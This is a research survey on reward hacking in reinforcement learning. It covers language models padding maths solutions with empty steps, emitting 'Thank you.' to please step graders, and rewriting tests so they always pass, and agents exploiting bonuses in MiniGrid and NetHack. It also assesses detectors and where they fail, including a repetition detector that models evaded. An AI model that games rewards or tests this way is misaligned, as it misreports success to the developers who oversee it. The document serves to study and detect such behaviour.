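Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text, so a low value suggests fluent writing.

An agent that pursues this bonus mostly improves at the task too, because the classifier also rewards praise. The bonus still looks easy to exploit, since ten tokens of praise earn 2 whatever else the text contains, but the worst likely outcome is text that repeats the same compliments. Such repetition would have reduced the variety of word pairs, which instead rose slightly. Perplexity would not reveal it, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The test also used a different classifier and different prompts from training, so the improvement can't come only from a quirk of the training classifier.

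Cao, Shu and colleagues also report gains in making text less toxic and in summarisation, supported by human evaluation. Learning was also faster when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 both wrote and critiqued the text.

### Padding the solution with trivial steps

In mathematics, a bonus for each step can diverge much further from the task. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model, which grades individual steps, added up to 1 for each step.

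| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| With a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| With step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| With normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| With step scores, Clip | 30.3% |
| With step scores, Delta | 30.7% |
| With step scores, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

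The score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures. The step scores did serious harm. The solutions contained many short steps that contributed nothing. One response to a question about a number sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", each of which scored above 0.9. Its total return was 146, compared with the 5 available for a correct answer. As training went on, the steps shrank to single words or even an emoji.

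Empty steps may have scored so well because of how the team labelled its training data. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Understand pattern" passes this test because the answer can still be reached after it, even though the step brings the solution no closer.

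Adding up the step scores lets the model exploit this weakness. Suppose a good solution has five steps that score 0.95 each, and the correct answer adds 5. Its total reward is 4.75 + 5 = 9.75. A response with 100 pointless steps that score 0.5 each gets 50 without giving an answer. The grader may score each pointless step well below a useful one, but any step that scores above zero still raises the total.

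Gao, Xu and colleagues confirmed the incentive without any training. When they added meaningless steps to correct solutions or repeated an existing step, the return went up. Because this padding reliably raises the return, noise can't be the main explanation. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, a trivial step that scores 0.98 still adds 0.48 to the return.

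Their first repair, Clip, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The second repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. For four steps with scores r₁ to r₄, the bonuses are

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁.

The last step gets no bonus because the answer check already covers it. A solution's bonuses add up to the first step's score, however long the solution is.

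Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it breaks the rule that a bonus must not depend on later actions, because each bonus includes the score of the next step. This dependence also lets the step scores affect what the model learns. When PPO updates a step, it counts only the rewards from that step onwards, which add up to that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. A good step therefore still gets more reward than a bad one, but the model can't accumulate score by writing more good steps.

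Both repairs stopped the collapse, but even the best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists Clip and Delta among the defences against repetition and excessive length.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

One mistake can invalidate a proof, so *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score instead of the sum of the step scores. Its method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and later steps a return of 0.

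If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, the scores sum to 1.3 and their minimum is −0.6. Ten more trivial steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.3 but leave the minimum unchanged. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and adds up the results as usual. In this example, the worst step gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained their step grader on human labels, so its errors didn't come from automatic completions. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The model had learned to write about how it would solve a problem without solving it. In one training example, the planning steps received positive scores and the faulty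 solution steps negative ones, so the sum encouraged planning and discouraged any attempt at the solution.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from checking final answers alone. But around step 270, after that version was saved, the grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the step grader alone.

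The minimum removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to write less. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a bad score, a one-step solution has a 5% chance of containing one, and a 20-step solution has a 64% chance. In the late failures, the model replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Another version of the method led the model to put everything into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the way they calculated the average reward for comparison, which penalised responses with more steps.

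Using known answers for only a tenth of the problems, about 800, prevented the late collapse and raised the average score to 53.3. Most of that improvement comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 questions. Without AMC23, the average is 45.9, compared with 45.3 for checking answers alone. The gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks for the other two models trained.

Even the combination failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores on Qwen2.5-7B. The model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer check at first accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model found forms of repetition that the detector missed. The task reward fell too, so this is not a clear case of task-reward exploitation. An agent that had found a reliable way to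 pass the check would have kept its task reward.

### Judges and rubrics

A language model prompted to judge a finished response can detect that nothing follows "Thank you.", but a step grader that reads left to right can't. Cheng and colleagues suggest graders that write out their assessments for a similar reason. But a more capable judge doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking, since robots learned to satisfy GPT-5 and Gemini. Dharna and colleagues also mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better.

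Judges can also fail by giving too little information. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of step rewards from a judge, from rules and from measures of the model's uncertainty, across three model sizes and two datasets. None of these rewards gave the model a useful signal to learn from. A good step in linear algebra was very different from a good step in logic, so a reward that made sense for one did not work for the other.

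With a rubric, the judge awards points for separate criteria, such as a correct result, a clear explanation and a mention of the method's limits. If the points are simply added, a model can offset a wrong result with features that are easier to supply, much as the maths model offset a missing answer with trivial steps. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest would prevent this, but the model could still write text that only appears to meet each criterion. This is an inference from the experiments with step scores, which don't show how often models trained on rubrics behave this way.

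### Errors at random and errors in the answer key

The task reward can also be wrong, for example when a program's tests miss a bug or an answer key contains a mistake. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors only slow training or also change its outcome. They study GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

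Let TPR be the fraction of correct responses that the check accepts, FPR the fraction of wrong responses that it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. If p is the probability of a wrong response, it changes during training at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. A check that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. When half of the responses are wrong, learning is then about 61% as fast as with a perfect check, but it leads to the same place. In experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The model does have to produce a correct response occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce.

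Some earlier studies reported that models learn well even when every answer in the training data is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of these datasets and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program failed to match equivalent answers written in different formats. After removing the problems with right answers, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answers were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. With half of the answers wrong, five improved algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO.

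These results are consistent if J is calculated separately for each question. Rad and colleagues changed rewards at random, so a correct response still earned more on average. Zhu and Kang gave each question a fixed wrong answer, so a correct response earns nothing and one particular mistake always earns 1. J is therefore negative for such a question, however reliable the check is on others. The wrong answers came from the model being trained, so it was already inclined to give them. Zhu and Kang report a 149% higher average reward on the noisy data. Because the model was earning the task reward by repeating its own mistakes, these errors are more like a flawed success check than like noise.

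Using random numbers as answers did even more damage, lowering accuracy below its level before training. The formula doesn't obviously predict this, because a random number almost never matches any response, which puts J near zero. This may be because GRPO magnifies rare rewards. If one response in a group of 16 matches by accident, its standardised reward is 3.9, so a few accidental matches could change the model a lot in useless ways.

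Errors in real datasets are less extreme but still harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a set of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

An exploited grader's errors differ from both kinds of label error because their rate depends on what the model has learned to write. Rad and colleagues note that TPR and FPR may drift during training. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct responses, 5% of ordinary wrong ones and every empty one. If 1% of the wrong responses are empty at first, FPR is about 6% and J is 0.84, so the grader appears very accurate. But an empty response earns more on average than a correct one, so training favours empty responses. Once they make up 90% of the wrong responses, J has fallen just below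 zero, although the grader has not changed.

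## How divergence can be detected when rewards are sparse

An agent on a sparse task usually has no earlier successes, so its success rate cannot fall as the maths models' accuracy did when they began to pad their solutions. If the agent collects a large bonus but never reaches the goal, it may be exploiting the bonus, or it may have learned the first half of the task and not yet found the second. The bonus and task-reward curves can look the same in both cases, so a developer needs either many more episodes or a different kind of evidence to tell which is happening.

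### What 500 failures rule out

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Wang and colleagues used trial runs of 500 episodes in MiniGrid. In a run of that length, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.7% chance of never succeeding, and one that succeeds 0.2% of the time has a 37% chance. A run with no successes is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 1% but weak evidence against 0.2%. The chance of seeing no successes falls to 5% after about 300 episodes at the 1% rate and 1,500 at the 0.2% rate.

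At the lower rate of 0.2%, an agent still reaches the goal about six times in a full run of 3,000 episodes, which might be enough for PPO to start learning. A developer who stops after 500 failed episodes could abandon a bonus that was about to work.

Agents change as they train, so using a single success rate p is a simplification. Even an exact success rate would not show whether an agent is exploiting the bonus. The circling agent's 5% on the 8×8 DoorKey grid was slightly better than the usual 2.3%, and an agent with a true rate of 2.3% would reach at least 5% in about 8% of 100-episode blocks.

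### A rule that compares reward with success

The simplest detector looks for a high reward alongside a low success rate. Wang and colleagues built one into their procedure for revising reward functions. After each trial run, it warned the language model of possible reward hacking if

mean total reward per episode > 0.5 and success rate < 0.2.

They describe it as a heuristic, not as proof of reward hacking.

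The rule should catch most agents that walk in circles. Circling yields more reward than reaching the goal once the bonus averages about 0.01 per step, which adds up to 6.4 over a 640-step episode, far above the cutoff. But the rule can also flag an agent that is making real progress, depending on the size of the bonuses. One revised function gave one-off bonuses of 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door. An agent that earned both in every episode, but had not yet reached the green square, would total 1.0 and trigger the warning. With one-off bonuses of 0.2 and 0.25, as in an earlier version, the same behaviour would total 0.45 and not trigger it.

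The rule can also miss a real flaw. That earlier version paid the agent for every step of holding the key, but the agent's 29% success rate was above the 20% limit, so the rule could not be triggered. The warnings repeated unchanged in every request probably prompted the language model to remove the repeated bonus.

Wang and colleagues varied the settings one at a time and measured how often the final agents succeeded. They used up to five seeds for the two thresholds and three for the length of the trial run.

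| Setting | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward cutoff 0.3 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Reward cutoff 0.5 (standard) | 94.2% | 53.2% |
| Reward cutoff 1.0 | 98.6% | 48.2% |
| Success limit 0.1 | 89.8% | 47.0% |
| Success limit 0.2 (standard) | 94.8% | 35.4% |
| Success limit 0.3 | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| Trial of 300 episodes | 67% | 49% |
| Trial of 500 episodes (standard) | 100% | 40% |
| Trial of 800 episodes | 98% | 100% |

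No threshold was best for both tasks. The three standard rows use the same settings, but their KeyCorridor results range from 35.4% to 53.2%, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance.

The longest trial runs look more promising, since all three KeyCorridor seeds reached 100%. A likely reason is that agents need the extra episodes to learn enough to get past the rule's limit, though three seeds are too few to be sure. Sampling error is probably not the reason, because if an agent's true success rate is 25%, an estimate from 500 episodes will usually be within 4 percentage points of it.

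### How reliable were the warnings?

In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the rule. They did the same with two other rules, one for bonuses too weak to help and one for learning that had stalled.

| Rules in use | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| Without the reward-hacking rule | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-bonus rule | 64% | 100% |
| Without the stalled-learning rule | 97% | 18% |

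Without the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. The team concludes that the rule had raised false alarms, which led the language model to change working reward functions unnecessarily. This is plausible, but the last row makes the evidence hard to trust. The stalled-learning rule can only trigger after more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it did nothing in these 500-episode trials. Removing it should have had no effect, but success fell by 53 points, so differences of that size can evidently arise by chance.

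Each row is an average of only three seeds, and KeyCorridor runs often end near 0% or 100%. If a procedure succeeds completely in 70% of runs and fails completely in the rest, all three seeds will succeed 34% of the time. In the threshold test, raising the reward cutoff should prevent false alarms much as removing the rule does, but KeyCorridor success was lower at the higher cutoffs.

Both tests measure whether the warnings led to better agents, not whether the warnings were correct. Checking their correctness would require someone to label each trial agent as exploiting the bonus or not, and the published results include no such labels.

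The false alarms in the robot tasks are much clearer. The running and hopping tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded every episode as a failure, even though the mean reward was around 2,000. The rule fired after every trial, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that compares the two halves of a trial and warns if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance. The new rule is also a weak way to detect reward hacking, because an agent's return usually rises as it gets better at exploiting its reward.

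### When both curves rise

No rule that compares the bonus with the task reward can detect exploitation of the task reward itself. Motif's agent got the same task reward for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one. It passed the Oracle check in about 30% of episodes, above the 20% limit, so it would have counted as a success under the rule. A higher limit would help only until the agent got better at hallucinating. Detecting this exploitation requires a separate measurement of what the agent did.

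A third measurement can help reveal divergence, as an Atari example shows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to fly a plane in Riverraid and rewarded them for surviving and for shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. They earned a high reward because they survived without shooting. The researchers also recorded the game's own score, which rises as the plane passes checkpoints and so did not rise while the plane stayed at the start.

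### What the other checks need and miss

The remaining checks all use more information than the two reward curves.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on each reward alone | Extra training runs | What each reward encourages | Exploits that depend on both |
| A success check on the true game state | Access to the game's internals and a known loophole | How many successes were genuine | Loopholes nobody has thought of |
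| Behavioural measures, such as dungeon depth | Knowledge of what genuine success involves | Successes that happened in the wrong way | Exploits that look normal on that measure |
| Maps of where the agent gets the bonus | The agent's position | False positive rewards | Whether the agent seeks them out |
| Watching episodes | A person's time | Behaviour nobody predicted | Rare exploits |

Training on the bonus alone, as in the ONI experiments, is a useful check for bonus exploitation. However, testing each reward separately would not have exposed Motif's hallucination routine.

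A corrected success check, like the one that rejects hallucinated Oracles, is most useful when it does not change the training reward, because changing the reward changes what the agent learns. If a developer trains on the original reward and records the corrected result separately, the difference between the original and corrected success counts is the number of false successes.

Recording the dungeon depth at each success can expose a false Oracle regardless of the trick that produced it, so this check requires less foresight. The average depth over all episodes would be harder to interpret because it mixes successes with failures, which are the majority.

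A map of false rewards is more informative when compared with maps of where the agent goes early and late in training. If the agent visits the falsely rewarded places more and more often, it is probably exploiting them. If it keeps visiting them about as often as an untrained agent would while learning lags behind, noise is a better explanation. Another test is to replay the same bonus values in random order. An agent can't exploit a bonus unconnected to its actions, so if success falls just as much with the shuffled bonus, noise alone could explain the loss.

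Watching episodes is the only check in the table that requires no guess about what might go wrong, but the choice of episodes matters. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, 20 episodes chosen at random contain no success 82% of the time. Watching successes is a better way to find task-reward exploitation, and watching the episodes with the largest bonus is a better way to find bonus exploitation. Nearly all of Motif's successes used the hallucination routine, so one or two recordings of successes would have been enough to reveal it. If only one success in ten used an exploit, a person who watched 20 successes would still miss it 12% of the time.

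### Scoring a known solution

None of these checks fully distinguishes an agent that prefers the bonus from one that hasn't found the goal yet. If the developer knows at least one way to complete the task, it can help to compare the total reward for that solution with the total reward for what the agent is doing now, using the same discount factor as training.

The circling agent, for example, has no incentive to change, even after it finds the goal, because circling earns more than solving the task. With γ = 0.99, a direct 18-step route through the DoorKey grid earns about 0.82 for the goal and at most 0.33 in forward-step bonuses, or 1.15 altogether. Walking round a large loop, with an average bonus of 0.016 per step, earns about 1.60. If the solution earned more, the agent might still be stuck, but each success would push it towards the solution.

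The calculation requires no training, and a person can supply the solution by playing the game once. Gao, Xu and colleagues did something similar when they padded correct maths solutions and found that the reward rose. The calculation can't detect task-reward exploitation. In a long game like NetHack, one human solution may also be a poor guide to what the agent could earn.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

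Researchers have also tried to automate detection. An early approach treated reward hacking as an anomaly, meaning behaviour that differs from that of an agent already known to be acceptable. Pan and colleagues tested this in simulations of road traffic and of a government's response to COVID. They trained networks of different sizes on flawed rewards and found that larger ones sometimes switched abruptly to a worse strategy. In one traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, smaller networks let a car merge onto a motorway, while larger ones kept it waiting on the ramp so that it didn't slow the others down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average journey.

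The detector had a trusted policy, which was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. It followed an unknown policy through several episodes and repeatedly asked how differently the trusted policy would act in the same situation. One measure of that difference is the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of action probabilities P and Q is

½ Σₐ ( √P(a) − √Q(a) )².

If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 and accelerates with probability 0.9, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 if the policies give every action the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. The detector used either the average distance over an episode or the difference between the largest and smallest distances. Another version used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure.

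Each score in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the detector gave the problematic policy a higher anomaly score than the acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
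| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% in at least one row, and none was best in every row. The samples are also small. The COVID test had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, and the best score corresponds to 37 correct pairs.

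Finding a trusted policy is the harder problem for a sparse task. An agent trained without a bonus on the 8×8 DoorKey grid learns almost nothing, so both a circling agent and a successful one would look very different from it. In NetHack, the careful agent trained only on Motif's bonus might serve as a reference. It normally attacks nearby monsters, so the hallucinating agent's habit of waiting beside one might stand out. But an agent that went down to find the real Oracle would stand out too, because the detector measures how unusual behaviour is, and success is unusual on a task that no agent has solved.

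### When the correlation breaks

*Correlated Proxies*, whose definition of reward hacking the first section described, suggests a different signal. Under the reference policy, a reasonable proxy should be correlated with the true reward:

r = E[ (proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy × (true − mean true)/σ_true ]

where each σ is a standard deviation and E averages over the steps the reference policy takes. *Correlated Proxies* reports a positive correlation in all five of its environments, which included traffic, insulin dosing and a language model. After training on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down in each one, and the agent earned less true reward than the reference policy. This happened because training led agents to situations that the reference policy hardly ever encountered, such as cars waiting on a ramp indefinitely.

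Pan and colleagues found a less clear pattern. They compared totals for whole episodes, using 30 episodes per policy. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, but it was still high for many agents that had hacked the reward. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one is based on steps and the other on episodes. A high correlation also doesn't rule out reward hacking, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of reward. If training lowers the true reward of every episode by the same amount, the correlation stays the same.

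Sparse rewards make this signal much weaker. If the reference policy never earns the task reward, σ_true is zero and the correlation is undefined. If it succeeds occasionally, the correlation is defined but can be misleading. For example, an agent that reaches the goal in 2.3% of 640-step episodes gets the task reward on roughly one step in 28,000. A bonus of 1 at the goal and on 1% of other steps would then have a correlation of only about 0.06 with a task reward of 1 at the goal. A one-off bonus for picking up the key may be exactly what the agent needs, but its correlation is just below zero because the agent picks up the key and reaches the goal on different steps.

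A developer can avoid this problem by comparing whole episodes to see whether those with a larger bonus succeed more often. But 500 episodes at a 2.3% success rate contain only about 12 successes, and a hallucinated Oracle still counts as a success.

A theorem in *Correlated Proxies* has the same difficulty. It gives a lower limit on how much the true reward has improved over the reference policy:

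true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, even if nobody has measured it for the new policy. Suppose the proxy has gained two standard deviations and χ² is 5. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward has gained at least 0.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.06, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

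The theorem also covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. If the reference never reaches the goal, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that does, even though reaching the goal is the change that designers want in a task with sparse rewards.

### Several detectors together

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors and tests them on Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. It reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes that experts labelled as hacked or not. For every 100 hacked episodes, the detectors would catch about 82 and raise about 23 false alarms.

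False alarms become a bigger problem when hacking is rare. If the ratio of normal to hacked episodes were ten times as high, and the detectors still flagged the same share of each, there would be about 225 false alarms for the same 82 catches, and precision would fall to 27%. The reported figures may also be somewhat optimistic because Shihab and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same labelled episodes, although they used cross-validation.

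Two of the detectors depend directly on the true reward. One tracks the ratio of proxy reward to true reward, and the other checks for a drop in their correlation within windows of 50 steps. On a sparse task, most windows contain no true reward, so the correlation is undefined. The ratio is also undefined until the agent succeeds.

Another detector needs only the agent's actions. It learns how often each action normally follows the previous two, then measures how surprising a new episode is:

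perplexity = 2^( −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁) )

where N is the number of actions. It flags episodes with unusually high perplexity. This could catch an agent that repeats a strange sequence, but it would probably miss one that walks in circles. If normal agents follow two forward steps with a third 80% of the time, an agent that only presses forward has a perplexity of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Such an episode would look unusually predictable, and the detector doesn't look for that.

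### Comparing attempts side by side

A language model can read a record of what an agent did and judge whether the agent hacked the reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 records of programming sessions, of which 249 were benign. A coding agent produced the records on request, and software engineers reviewed them. The models judged either one record at a time or a group of up to ten that mixed benign and hacked sessions.

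The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacked sessions and one for recognising benign ones, not the share of hacks caught. If the single-record test used the dataset's natural mix, random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 would have done worse than chance. It did only moderately well on groups. The judges had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code. They did better when the group contained more benign examples. The test covered models available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

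The same approach could work for games, with descriptions or videos of several successful episodes instead of programming sessions. A judge that saw one agent reach the Oracle on the seventh level and another succeed on the first might well notice the difference. But both kinds of episode would be hard to get from the same agent. Motif's hallucinating agent almost never left the first level, so its successes would have contained little except the exploit. The genuine examples would have to come from people or another agent, such as the one trained with the reworded prompt.

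### Reading the agent's internal activity

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined a model's internals rather than its output. They trained two small language models (3 and 4 billion parameters) on programming problems and deliberately let them change the tests that determined their reward, so the models could earn reward without solving the problems.

To build the detector, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In each pair, one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the fault or fixing it first. They recorded the model's internal activity h for each sentence and averaged the differences over 60 pairs:

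d = average of (h_shortcut − h_proper)

The score for a new attempt is the product h · d, which is high when the model's internal activity points in the shortcut direction. This score ranked a hacked attempt above an ordinary one 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did so only 51% to 57% of the time, so the detector was not just responding to how the text was written. A direction for deception tracked the hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

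The result is strong, but it covers only one kind of hack. Every hack involved rewriting the tests, which a simple program could have detected by checking whether they had changed. The method would be more valuable for hacks that such a check would miss, but the experiment doesn't show whether it works on them.

Wu and Tang used several detectors to penalise suspicious attempts during training. Without a penalty, the larger model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time. The best penalty based on internal activity reduced this to 24.9%, while an ordinary language model judge that read only the attempts reduced it to 31.6%. Another penalty that used the same internal score left the rate at 64.8%, so how the penalty was applied mattered at least as much as which detector was used.

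The timing of the hacking is probably the most relevant finding for sparse tasks. At first, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions usually failed the new tests too. After about ten training steps, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting, this time with tests that always passed. A developer who checked at step 20 would have thought the hacking had stopped.

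The models returned to hacking sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. When the problems were easier, one model didn't return to hacking, but the other still did. A shortage of reward for solving the task seems to make hacking more likely, and an agent on a sparse task has that shortage from the start. A single check early in training that finds no hacking is therefore weak evidence that the agent won't hack later.

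The detector would be harder to use in a game. Most small game-playing networks don't process sentences, so a developer couldn't find a general shortcut direction in their internal activity by giving them examples in English. The developer would need game situations labelled as honest play or exploitation, and would have to know what the exploit looks like to collect them. There is also no obvious reason to expect a detector trained on circling in MiniGrid to recognise a hallucinated Oracle.

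### Testing detectors on known exploits

Measuring how well a detector works is difficult when nobody knows which agents are hacking, so recent testbeds deliberately include known flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to text games so that a program can check whether an agent used them. This gives every episode a reliable label without judgment from a person or another language model.

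*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six training runs in which a language model learned to satisfy a biased grader, for example by praising its own answer. The detectors had access to the model's responses, but not to the unbiased score or the point at which hacking began. Even with the hidden information, the researchers could not always locate that point precisely. They placed it within 4 steps in one run, but only within 142 in another. A detector whose alarm comes a little early or late may therefore be as accurate as the label.

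Text games are closer to NetHack than programming tests are, because an agent has to act over many steps and can reach the same reward in different ways. But the agents in these testbeds are language models that start with a lot of knowledge. Many can understand a loophole as soon as they see it, and some write down reasoning that a judge can read. A small PPO agent has to find the exploit by chance, and it leaves only a record of its actions. Results from language-model testbeds are therefore better evidence about judges that compare behaviour with the intended goal than about detectors that depend on written reasoning or internal concepts.

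Loopholes built in on purpose may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because their designers needed a way to verify them. The Oracle task could be a harder test. Researchers could train agents with the original success check and label each success with the corrected one, keeping the labels hidden from the detector. The detector would have to find the hallucination from recordings of play, which is how the Motif paper found it.
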